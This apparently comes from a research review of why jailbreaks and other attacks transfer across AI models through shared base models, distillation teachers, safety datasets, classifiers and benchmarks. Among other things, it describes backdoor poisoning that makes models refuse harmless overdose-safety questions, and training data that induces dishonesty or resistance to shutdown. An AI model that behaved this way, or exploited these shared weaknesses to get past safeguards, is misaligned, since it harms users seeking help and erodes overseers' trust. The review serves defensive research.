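To test whether similarity causes attacks to transfer, Angell and colleagues made some pairs of models more alike through distillation, training a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added 5,120 of the student's own refusals to the training data to preserve its ability to refuse. The data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

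The researchers did this with three teacher-student pairs, each combining models from two different families. The largest change came with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma teacher. Their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the number of neighbors they shared for each prompt rose from about 44 out of 100 to about 59.

After this training, jailbreaks that were strong against the student worked better against the teacher in all three pairs. This held for both the original 10,329 inputs and new attacks made for the student. Shared safety data alone should not produce this effect, because the student received none of the teacher's safety data. The result fits the earlier finding that digit classifiers distilled from one teacher became easier to break as a group.

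But the experiment doesn't rule out safety data as one cause. The teacher had already been through safety training, and its harmless answers may reflect that training, for example in a cautious tone. Distillation can also change which jailbreaks count as strong against the student. If only the most powerful jailbreaks still counted as strong, they would tend to work better on the teacher regardless of how similar the two models were.

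### The same safety training on different base models

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to models with different origins. They started with 75 base models of one billion parameters each, three for each of 25 collections of training text. The three models for each collection came from separate training runs that differed only in random choices. Each base model then went through the safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models.

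The team gave every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 responses to each. For every pair of models, they compared how often each prompt got past the two models' refusals. The last column of the table shows what share of the prompts that worked at least nine times in ten on one model were equally reliable on the other.

| What two models share besides safety training | Correlation across prompts | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
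|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same training text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Sharing a base model mattered about five times as much as sharing the training text. When the team repeated part of the experiment with other public safety data, the base model mattered just as much. WildGuard, the main grader, missed many refusals, but the researchers' own labels for four of the models showed the same pattern.

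This is good evidence that two models with the same safety training can have different weak points. It is weaker evidence that safety data doesn't matter, because the models in the last row shared only their safety training and more than half of the reliable jailbreaks still carried over. This is probably due partly to the shared safety data and partly to jailbreaks that would work on almost any small model.

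For one group of prompts, the team could subtract how hard each request was to refuse and how powerful each type of jailbreak was. The correlation then fell to about 0.37 for models with different bases and different text, but stayed close to 0.95 for models with the same base.

In the earlier experiments on credit and census records, shared data had a more consistent effect than a shared base model. For jailbreaks, the base model seems to matter more. Companies that build chatbots on the same Llama or Qwen model may therefore share many weak points, even if each does its own safety training. But the models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

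### Which attacks can transfer in theory

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on the representations inside it. They start with a simple network whose output is

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the representation of the input x, and w is a list of weights that turns the representation into an output. A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is a matrix that rearranges the representation and Q⁻¹ undoes the rearrangement. The two cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any change to the input that harms one network does exactly the same harm to the other.

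By contrast, adding δ to the representation itself shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). The harm is the same only if the two representations line up. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the share of the harm that carries over is zero on average, with a typical size of √(2/(πH)), or about 1.2% for a representation with 4,096 numbers.

The team's experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Attacks that altered inputs transferred between ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points, while attacks that altered internal representations mostly did not. Internal attacks also failed to transfer between independently made language models, but they transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama model, whose representations were almost identical.

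The theory may also explain why two 2024 studies could not find jailbreak images that transferred between models that read pictures and text. Many of these models have an added component that converts a picture into a representation, and each model's component does this differently. A jailbreak image therefore behaves like an internal attack, although the user sends it as an input.

The mathematical result assumes that both networks compute the same function, which guarantees that attacks on inputs will transfer. Real models are only roughly alike, and in the team's tests a single text jailbreak could work every time on one new model and never on another. The theory also shows that attacks on internal representations may not transfer, but this offers little reassurance for text chatbots, because outsiders normally can't reach those representations and have to attack through the input.

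*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also traces transfer to how models arrange concepts internally. In its account, models store more concepts than their representations have dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and attacks exploit the overlap. When strong correlations in the training data led two models to arrange their concepts alike, 98% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when the only correlations were between pairs of concepts, and 5% when there were none. Here the structure of ordinary training data was enough to produce transfer without any shared safety tool.

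### When a defense makes attacks transfer better

Adversarial training, a common way to protect image classifiers, trains a model on attacked pictures as well as ordinary ones. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested how this training affects the transfer of attacks between models. They made attacks using small classifiers of four designs and tried them on larger classifiers of eight designs. Each design had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The table gives the share of attacked pictures that the target still labeled correctly, so a lower figure means the attack transferred better.

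| Model used to make the attack | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training protected the target models against attacks developed on ordinary models, but made them much more vulnerable than ordinary targets to attacks developed on other adversarially trained models. The researchers think this is because adversarially trained models rely on features of the whole object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while ordinary models rely more on details such as feather texture. Different models learn the same large features, so an attack that disrupts those features works on many models.

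The attacks in this experiment made fairly large changes to the pictures. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that changes of this size can lower accuracy just by spoiling the picture, without exploiting any shared weakness. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because attacks from both kinds of model had the same size limit.

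Wang and colleagues also ran their own test with changes a quarter as large. They made attacks using one defense that cleans up a picture before it reaches the classifier, then tried them on other such defenses in front of the same classifier. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, although the defenses ranged from simple filters and compression to AI image generators. Defenses that work in different ways can therefore share weak points if they are designed for the same goal.

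This is a warning for developers of jailbreak defenses, but the figures may not apply to chatbots. Neither study tested refusal training, and Meade and colleagues found that the chatbots with the most thorough safety training were also poor sources of transferable attacks.

### How much different safety tools could help

Recent tests give conflicting results on whether attacks transfer between model families. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), attacks made for one model kept part of their effect on others in its family but largely failed on models from other families. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), by contrast, attacks that had beaten a Qwen agent at least twice in three tries also beat agents from two other families more than 80% of the time. This held for every defense in the study when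 only the model changed. The two target models had only 12 and 30 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the leading commercial models.

Using different refusal-training data would probably stop only some attacks from transferring between chatbots, and fewer if the chatbots share a base model. The size of this effect is uncertain because the experiments vary base models much more thoroughly than safety data.

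Replacing a shared safety classifier could make a bigger difference, since an input that gets past one copy gets past every identical copy. Angell and colleagues recommend relying more on classifiers outside the chatbot, partly because developers can upgrade them separately.

A rough example compares the two kinds of change. Suppose a jailbreak has beaten both the chatbot and the classifier at one service. Assume it also beats a second service's chatbot 75% of the time if the two chatbots share a base model and 60% of the time if they don't, based on rounded figures from Chang and colleagues. Assume too that it gets past a different classifier half the time, a figure invented for illustration.

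| | Identical classifiers | Different classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 75% | 38% |
| Different base models | 60% | 30% |

In this example, changing the classifier halves transfer, while changing the base model cuts it by a fifth. Changing the classifier would help less if the same disguise tended to fool both chatbots and classifiers, or if separately built classifiers had similar weak points. Research on deepfake detectors, which also sort content into two classes, suggests that separately built classifiers might have such similarities. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) linked transfer to shared designs, pretraining (the general training before a model learns its specific task) and training data. The most important factor depended on the attack.

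Defenders can also use transfer. A jailbreak made for a large model may also work on a small one, so Cai and colleagues had small models answer each prompt first and ran a safety classifier on their answers. This reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average compared with running Llama Guard 2 on the prompt alone, although the results varied widely.

Even with different classifiers and different base models, 30% of the jailbreaks in the example still work on the second service. If each jailbreak succeeded or failed independently, an attacker with ten would have about a 97% chance that at least one worked there. Using different safety tools would force attackers to collect more jailbreaks, but it would not stop someone who already had many.

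## What shared training data and teacher models pass on

A fault in shared training data is harder to remove than a fault in a shared classifier. Developers can replace the classifier once they find the fault, but every model trained on the faulty data may already have learned from it. Models can pick up shared faults in three ways. The labels may be wrong or cover too little, someone may have planted a hidden behavior in the data, or a developer may train a model on another model's answers and copy its weaknesses along with its skills.

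### Wrong labels in HH-RLHF

At least five developers have used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset to build classifiers. By 2024, it had also helped train more than 200 other models, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024). Each record contains a conversation with two possible replies and marks the one that a paid worker preferred. In one record, a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving. The worker preferred a reply that suggested trying to drive as a test over one that advised against driving drunk and offered to call a car.

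*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google found this record and thousands of other suspect ones. For each record, the team picked the 15 others with the most similar prompts. A Qwen model estimated the probability of the worker's choice, first from the record alone and then with one of the similar records as an example. If the examples shifted the estimate by an unusual amount, the team gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the record and the similar record that clashed with it most, and Gemini judged whether either label was wrong. In 8,500 such pairs from the training data, it found 3,873 flawed records.

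Gemini also judged 14.9% of 1,490 randomly chosen records to be wrong, which would mean about 24,000 in the whole training set. But no person checked these verdicts, and AI judges differ on what counts as a clear error. In the dataset's separate test set, Gemini flagged 191 errors, and judges from Meta and Anthropic both agreed with it on only 38. If agreement were as rare in the training data, all three judges would agree that about 3% of the records are wrong.

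Isolated labeling mistakes seem to do limited damage. When Song and colleagues trained a Qwen model on the full dataset, it favored the worker's choice in only 41% of the records that Gemini had flagged as wrong, compared with 71% of a clean sample. The model mostly went against the wrong labels, probably because similar records with correct labels outweighed them. Correcting the flagged records raised the model's accuracy on the test set by only about half a percentage point.

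The audit checks for labels that clash with those of similar records. It may therefore have missed a more damaging kind of mistake, because if the workers had misjudged a whole category of request in the same way, their labels would not clash.

### Faults that run through a whole dataset

Chehbouni and colleagues found a more consistent fault in the part of HH-RLHF meant to make models harmless. Workers marked the more harmful of two replies, and the other became the preferred one, however bad it was. The researchers read about 4,200 of these preferred replies, a tenth of the total.

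| Preferred reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, a repeated question or a failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

The workers may have compared every pair correctly, but developers often train a model to imitate the preferred replies, and most of these are poor examples of how to refuse.

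To see what models learn from the data, the researchers trained three older models from different developers, each once on only the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and once on the full dataset. They then measured how often each model refused harmless and harmful prompts from XSTest, a test for false refusals.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused: helpfulness data only | Harmless prompts refused: full dataset | Harmful prompts refused: full dataset |
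|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 62.5% |

All three models learned to refuse harmful requests but also began refusing harmless ones. The researchers chose old models because these had had little safety training, which made it easier to trace the change to the dataset. However, they tried no other safety dataset, so safety training in general may have caused some of the false refusals. They also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the count could include apologies for not understanding a question.

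Two results suggest that the content of HH-RLHF was at least partly responsible. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its answers, up from 0.1%. This fits the dataset, which has many preferred replies in which a model had failed to understand. GPT-2 also refused 92% of harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans but 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words for some groups, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", are more common in the harmlessness part of the dataset, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness part. When the researchers removed every record whose prompt contained one of 50 such words, false refusals fell for GPT-2 and OPT but rose slightly for Pythia.

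The harmlessness data also has gaps. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the workers' prompts into ten topics, including theft, drugs, pranks and racist language. No topic is specifically about biological weapons or hacking, although "other illegal activities" may include some requests of this kind. Another topic consists of harmless questions, such as whether time flows only forward.

### Labels on hard cases

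People also disagree with the labels in newer datasets. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) reports new human labels for 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset made for the WildGuard classifier. The new labels matched the old ones for only 72% of them. WildGuard's developers had found a 92% match when they compared 500 prompt labels with human votes.

Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts that their own classifiers were unsure about, so the lower figure is not an error rate for the whole dataset. The new annotators also often disagreed with one another, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But WildGuardMix marks 70% of the chosen prompts as adversarial, meaning someone wrote them to get past safeguards. The labels are therefore least certain for the kind of prompt an attacker would use, and any classifier trained on them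 may learn the same doubtful answers.

Some apparent labelling errors arise because datasets label different things. In BeaverTails, another popular safety dataset, annotators labelled a question and its answer together, so a harmful question followed by a refusal counts as safe. Many other datasets would label the question itself as harmful. *CourtGuard* (2026) traces many disputed BeaverTails labels to this difference and notes that the dataset's annotators agreed on only 81.68% of safety judgments. A developer who merges BeaverTails with other datasets without adjusting for this difference can give a classifier contradictory examples.

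Relabelling everything under one policy removes such contradictions but can introduce new shared mistakes. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a collection drawn from nine safety datasets. Three language models labelled each item, and people reviewed the items on which the models disagreed. The models agreed on 20,133 items, and those labels went into the collection without human review. Different models often make the same mistakes, so some of those labels are probably wrong.

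### Poisoned data that raises benchmark scores

Data poisoning means adding examples to training data to make a model misbehave. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only with inputs the attacker has chosen. A poisoned dataset can spread only if developers use it. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether higher benchmark scores could give developers a reason to use one in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*.

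The team tested two small open models on three tasks in five scenarios, for 30 settings in total. The attacker controlled the training data, the benchmark's test items or both, depending on the scenario. Benchmark scores rose in all 30 settings. The hidden behavior appeared between 82.3% and 100% of the time on new inputs meant to trigger it.

One task used FalseReject, a dataset and benchmark for reducing false refusals. The hidden behavior was to refuse harmless requests about preventing self-harm or reducing the risks of drug use. The next table shows the results when the attacker controlled only the training data.

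| Model | Harmless-request score before | Harmless-request score after | Refusals on the two targeted topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.0 | 90.3 | 91.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.2 | 86.6 | 99.7% |

A model with this hidden behavior would almost always refuse to help someone asking how to keep a friend safe from an overdose. A developer looking at the benchmark scores would still think the false refusals were mostly gone, because in this scenario the benchmark included no questions on the two topics. Models from two different companies learned the same behavior, so a popular poisoned dataset could put it into many products.

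The higher score came from the rest of the data, which was useful, and the comparison model had not trained on any FalseReject examples. When the attacker controlled only the training data, adding more poison reduced the improvement. An attacker therefore has to offer developers a useful dataset, which takes more work than adding bad examples to a worthless one.

The backdoor's hidden behavior still appeared at least 90.3% of the time in scenarios where the developer used a language model to rewrite poisoned test items and discarded any versions too similar to the originals. Two existing methods for filtering suspicious training data caught few of the poisoned examples.

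Preference training was much less vulnerable. When Wu and colleagues poisoned pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the hidden behavior appeared at most 30% of the time. They ran each setting only once and used models with three or four billion parameters in the main tests. They also did not test whether real developers would adopt the data. Adoption may depend on who publishes the data as well as on the scores.

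### Harmful side effects of ordinary-looking data

Even without an attacker, developers can spread a fault by using training data that looks harmless. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case at Anthropic in which a dataset for teaching business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The company discovered this only after releasing the model, and used what it learned to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

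Ye and colleagues built an automated search for more datasets like this. They found 6,575, each of which makes a model more likely to show one of eight behaviors, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. Each dataset has only about 150 examples, and AI judges rated many of them as natural as real training data. The search used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, but many of the datasets had the same effect on larger models and on models from other families.

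Reading training data gives little warning of the behavior it will produce. Machine-learning researchers who studied examples from 64 datasets identified a resulting behavior 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time, so AI screening could help. But the search was designed to find harmful side effects, so the results don't show how common they are in ordinary datasets. Developers would also normally mix 150 examples into a much larger collection, which might weaken the effect.

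The most extreme version of this problem is subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through data that never mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 (as cited by Ye and colleagues) that students could pick up a teacher's preference for certain animals or trees, as well as harmful tendencies, from number sequences, code or written reasoning. A developer who removed every harmful sentence from a teacher's answers might therefore still pass on a bad trait.

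It is less clear whether complex safety weaknesses spread this easily. In their search, Ye and colleagues found that methods based on subliminal learning worked better for simple preferences than for open-ended behaviors.

### Counting the attacks needed to break a group

Distillation may spread a teacher's weaknesses widely because many developers use the same few teachers. DeepSeek, for example, trained Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model, which gave models from Alibaba and Meta a common teacher. To measure the effect on a group of models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use systemic adversarial robustness, which is the smallest number of attacks needed to break a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models in the group. They score each harmful request separately and count a model as broken if any of the attacks works on it. If no set of attacks can break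 the chosen share, the score is 1.

Suppose two groups have four models each. In group A, one attack breaks three of the models and another breaks the fourth. In group B, a different attack breaks each model.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Models that can be broken when attacked separately | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Score for breaking all four models | 2/4 | 4/4 |
| Score for breaking 75% of the models | 1/4 | 3/4 |

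Tests of individual models would show no difference between the groups, because an attacker who makes a separate attack for each model succeeds every time in both.

Finding the smallest number of attacks that together break every model is impractical for language models, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it. They look for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat the search on the rest. This can overstate the number of attacks needed. Suppose there are six models, and one attack breaks models 1 to 4, another breaks 1, 2 and 5, and a third breaks 3, 4 and 6. The second and third attacks are enough to break all six, but the procedure chooses the first attack because it breaks the most models, and then needs the other two as well.

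The team proved that if every search finds the best available attack, the estimate for breaking eight models is at most about three times the true minimum. Real searches can miss attacks, though, and there is no general limit on the error this causes.

### Robustness after training on the same teacher

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested two groups of language models before and after distillation. One had eight models from five developers, and the other had five Qwen models and one Llama model. Both groups trained first on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus. The table gives the number of attacks needed to break every model in the group, averaged over 100 harmful requests.

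| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Six models | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |

By the end, an attacker needed 29% fewer attacks to break the eight models and 47% fewer to break the six. Most of the decline for the eight came after training on DeepSeek-R1, and most of the decline for the six came after training on Claude Opus, so neither teacher was consistently worse.

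Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also followed ten small models as they were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Systemic robustness, measured as the attacks needed to break 85% of the group, fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. The group measure also showed a clear drop earlier in training. They conclude that it is a more sensitive warning of risk to the whole group.

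### Did the models inherit weaknesses from their teachers?

The results show that these groups became easier to break, but not that the models inherited the same weaknesses from a teacher. Further training could weaken refusals in each model separately, whatever the source of the training data. Separating the two explanations would require a control group in which the same models trained on outputs from different teachers, or on a similar amount of text from no teacher. Neither the main paper nor its appendix reports one.

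Even the gap between 15.0% and 5.3% could arise without any shared weakness. Suppose each of ten models resists any given attack 75% of the time, independently of the others. An attacker who tries one attack after another needs 7.2 attacks on average to break nine models, the smallest number that makes up at least 85% of the group. If each model's resistance drops to 71%, a fall of 5.3%, the attacker needs only 6.1 attacks, a fall of 15%. This match depends on the invented starting figure of 75%. With a starting resistance of 50%, the same relative fall in resistance would reduce the number of attacks by only about 6%. The team's attacks were also designed to break many models at once, unlike those in this example. Still, the two percentages alone are not enough to conclude that the models' weaknesses became more alike.

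Another problem is that the scoring rule counts a model as broken without any attack if it answers the plain harmful request. If eight models each need a separate attack and training then makes two of them answer the plain request, the number of attacks needed falls from eight to six. The group is less safe, but the remaining six still have no weakness in common.

The six-model group is particularly hard to interpret. The appendix lists the group's original members as base models without safety training, so they had few learned refusals to lose. Distillation may have made them better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also don't report individual robustness for the six-model or eight-model group, so it's unclear how much of the decline came from each model getting weaker separately.

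Their earlier test on digit classifiers is stronger evidence of a shared weakness, because the group became easier to fool while individual models hardly did. But all the students trained on the same new images and the same teacher's labels, so either could be responsible. Angell and colleagues' experiment with teacher-student pairs is still the best evidence that distillation spreads weaknesses between language models.

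## Whether safety benchmarks reward fitting the test

A good benchmark score means little unless it predicts how a safeguard will handle requests that aren't on the test. If many developers aim at the same few tests for years, scores can rise faster than safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, links this to Goodhart's law, a rule from economics that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

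### How a field can overfit without cheating

Benchmark scores can mislead even when no attacker has poisoned the benchmark. Researchers publish their test prompts on the web, where developers collect training text. Some of the filters developers use to select high-quality text increase the risk of training on those prompts. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, describes an experiment in which researchers hid 35 benchmark documents among about 100,000 others and ran four filters on them. The filters that made training most efficient also tended to rank the benchmark documents highest, so a developer who picks a good filter may unknowingly let in more test items.

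Test items can also enter training data when a developer merges public datasets. In *Baszta* (2026), the developers of a Polish safety classifier compared their training data with six public benchmarks before reporting any scores. They had already trained on one of the six, PL-Guard. The classifier detected unsafe text in PL-Guard with an F1 score of 0.997, which the developers attributed to memorization and left out of their results. They checked only for identical wording, so they would have missed paraphrases and translations.

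Developers also keep whatever scores well. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each of which answers 10% of harmful requests, and tests them on 100 prompts. If the versions err independently, the best one will answer only about five of the 100 on average, through luck alone. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the model will look about twice as safe as it is, although nobody trained it on the test. The same happens across a field when researchers publish only the defenses that did best on a popular benchmark. Readers could see this risk more easily if papers included error bars, but a review cited by Ulurmak and Kurban found that only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

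### The same requests in four benchmarks

Reporting several benchmarks protects against this only if the benchmarks differ. Four popular ones have prompts in common or modeled on one another.

| Benchmark | Harmful prompts | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 | A language model wrote them |
| HarmBench (2024) | 510 | Researchers wrote them, modeling 200 on AdvBench and a 2023 competition |
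| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100 | 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench or the competition, 55 new |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | 313 | About 70% new, 10% from AdvBench, 20% from other sources |

Most of the prompts in JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT are new, so direct copying is only part of the problem. AdvBench is also repetitive. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 of its prompts ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model that learns to refuse that one request gains almost five percentage points on AdvBench.

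Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured repetition in safety benchmarks with software that scores how similar two prompts are. More than 45% of AdvBench's prompts were nearly identical to another prompt by a strict standard, and only about 11% were unique by a looser one, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school math problems. HarmBench had much less repetition, with 16% duplicates by the looser standard. Golchin and Wetter also found that models that had seemed reasonably safe mostly complied with the same requests once they were reworded to no longer sound alarming.

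A study can appear to use many tests while relying on few requests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports one safety score from 1,600 cases, which combine 16 jailbreaks with the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. A second score comes from a different attack on the same 100 requests, so both scores miss any kind of harm that those requests leave out. The study also used a single AI grader for its safety tests, replacing StrongREJECT's own grader, to make the results comparable.

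Reusing tests makes results easier to compare. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different test setups in earlier work on automated attacks, and showed that response length alone could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. They set aside 100 of their prompts for development and forbade tuning on the other 410 or on prompts with the same meaning. But a developer can follow that rule and still pick the version of a model that happens to score best on the test prompts.

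### Ten classifiers on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested whether safety classifiers do as well on new prompts as on public ones. Young gave ten open classifiers 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. The public prompts included prompts from JailbreakBench, jailbreaks shared online and harmless conversations. A classifier scored a point for flagging a harmful prompt or allowing a harmless one.

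The table covers the nine classifiers for which Young lists separate scores. The last two columns are estimates based on those scores, assuming that each classifier handled new harmless prompts as well as it handled harmless prompts overall.

| Classifier | Score, public prompts | Score, new prompts | Gap in points | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
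| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84% | 38% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 34% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
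| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 48% |

Qwen3Guard did best on the public prompts and had the largest drop. A buyer who relied on the public score would have chosen a classifier that caught fewer than a third of the new harmful prompts.

Some of the other gaps are misleading, because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A classifier that allows nearly everything gets most of its points from harmless prompts, so its score falls when they make up a smaller share of the test. Llama Guard 3 8B has a gap of 26.2 points, but it caught nearly the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, about 22% of the public ones and 19% of the new ones. This difference in mix doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's result, since it recognized harmful and harmless public prompts about equally well.

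Young argues that buyers should judge classifiers mainly by how well they handle unfamiliar prompts, and recommends considering Granite Guardian 3.2 5B for that reason. But a small gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar prompts is a poor guide by itself, because random guessing would produce no gap. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, but it also misjudged about a third of the harmless prompts in the whole test. In 11.1% of cases, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, sometimes producing the harmful content it should have blocked. NVIDIA's Nemotron classifier answered instead of classifying in 13.6% of cases.

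Young also found 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten classifiers misjudged, mostly role-play jailbreaks and requests presented as research. If the classifiers had made independent mistakes at the rates Young reports, there would have been only about 140. The classifiers come from competing companies, so the overlap is evidence that separately built classifiers share many blind spots.

### Contamination or harder prompts

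Young suggests that classifiers may have trained on the public prompts, but accepts that the experiment can't prove it. The new prompts could have been harder. Young wrote them to test kinds of attack that seemed likely to work, and many present a harmful request as part of ordinary business or research. The classifiers misjudged 96.8% of the 28 business prompts. JailbreakBench's prompts are mostly blunt requests, and the classifiers misjudged between 8.9% and 27.8% of them in each category.

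Results on other public prompts also suggest that contamination is not the whole explanation. The classifiers misjudged 56.9% of jailbreaks that had circulated online since 2022 or 2023. At least 146 of the 291 prompts that most classifiers misjudged must also be public, because only 145 prompts were new.

Some of the new labels are debatable too. In one prompt, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. Young's annotators agreed closely with one another, but a classifier trained to detect violence or hate could reasonably call that request safe. With only 145 new prompts, each score also has a margin of error of about 8 points, which could explain Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's whole gap but is much too small to explain Qwen3Guard's.

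To separate contamination from difficulty, researchers would need a third set of prompts that are new but otherwise like the public ones. People who had never seen the classifiers' results could write a counterpart to each public prompt, matching its style and kind of harm and keeping the same share of harmless requests across the set. If Qwen3Guard scored about 90% on these counterparts and 34% on Young's prompts, difficulty would explain the drop. If it scored 50% on the counterparts, it would have learned something specific to the public prompts. Researchers with access to the training data could also search it for test items, as the Polish classifier's developers did.

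A control that takes less work is to train a classifier on several datasets and test it on another that was left out of training. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Fomin that compared this with the usual method, in which training and test prompts come from the same datasets. The usual method inflated a standard accuracy measure by up to 8.4 points. That is much less than Qwen3Guard's drop, although the two experiments used different classifiers and measures.

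### A detector that went from perfect to zero

Neves and colleagues also report a more extreme result for protectai-v2, a widely used detector of prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions). It had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on 50 prompts that overlapped with public data, but scored 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts, half of them harmful, because it caught none of the harmful ones. Neves and colleagues consider this evidence of memorization.

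The result is a good reason to distrust the perfect score, but weak evidence of memorization. Neves and colleagues don't count how many of the 50 prompts overlapped with public data, or show that protectai-v2 was trained on them. More importantly, the smaller set contains injections and jailbreaks, while JailbreakBench mostly contains harmful requests that don't try to override anything. A detector built only to find injections should let those requests through, so a score of zero may mean it worked as intended.

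GuardNet, a competing detector developed by Neves and colleagues, also scored lower on JailbreakBench (0.71) than on the small set (0.92), which they had used to adjust it. Its JailbreakBench score was only slightly above the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging every prompt, and it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless prompts.

### Graders that make the same mistake everywhere

Even a benchmark with secret prompts, such as AILuminate, can give misleading results if its graders mislabel responses. When many studies use the same grader, its mistakes affect all their results, and running more studies with that grader doesn't average the mistakes out.

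Many graders in early jailbreak research counted an attack as successful if the model didn't refuse, even when the answer was useless. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a jailbreak that supposedly worked 43% of the time on GPT-4, and got mostly vague or incoherent answers. They then compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses on a scale from 0 to 1. A grader that searched for refusal phrases rated responses 0.48 higher than people did, on average.

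That grader also tended to give higher scores to jailbreaks that people found less useful. This is probably because, as Souly and colleagues found, jailbreaks that overcome a model's refusals often make it less competent. Developers who relied on such a grader could have spent most of their effort defending against the jailbreaks least useful to attackers.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six graders with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples. The last two columns of the table show the attack success rate each grader would give, based on its error rates, if the true rate were 20% or 5%.

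| Grader | Harmless responses marked harmful | Harmful responses missed | Reported rate if the true rate is 20% | Reported rate if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 64.2% | 9.1% | 70% | 66% |
| HarmBench classifier | 26.8% | 12.7% | 39% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.2% | 10.9% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.6% | 5.5% | 28% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 26% | 14% |
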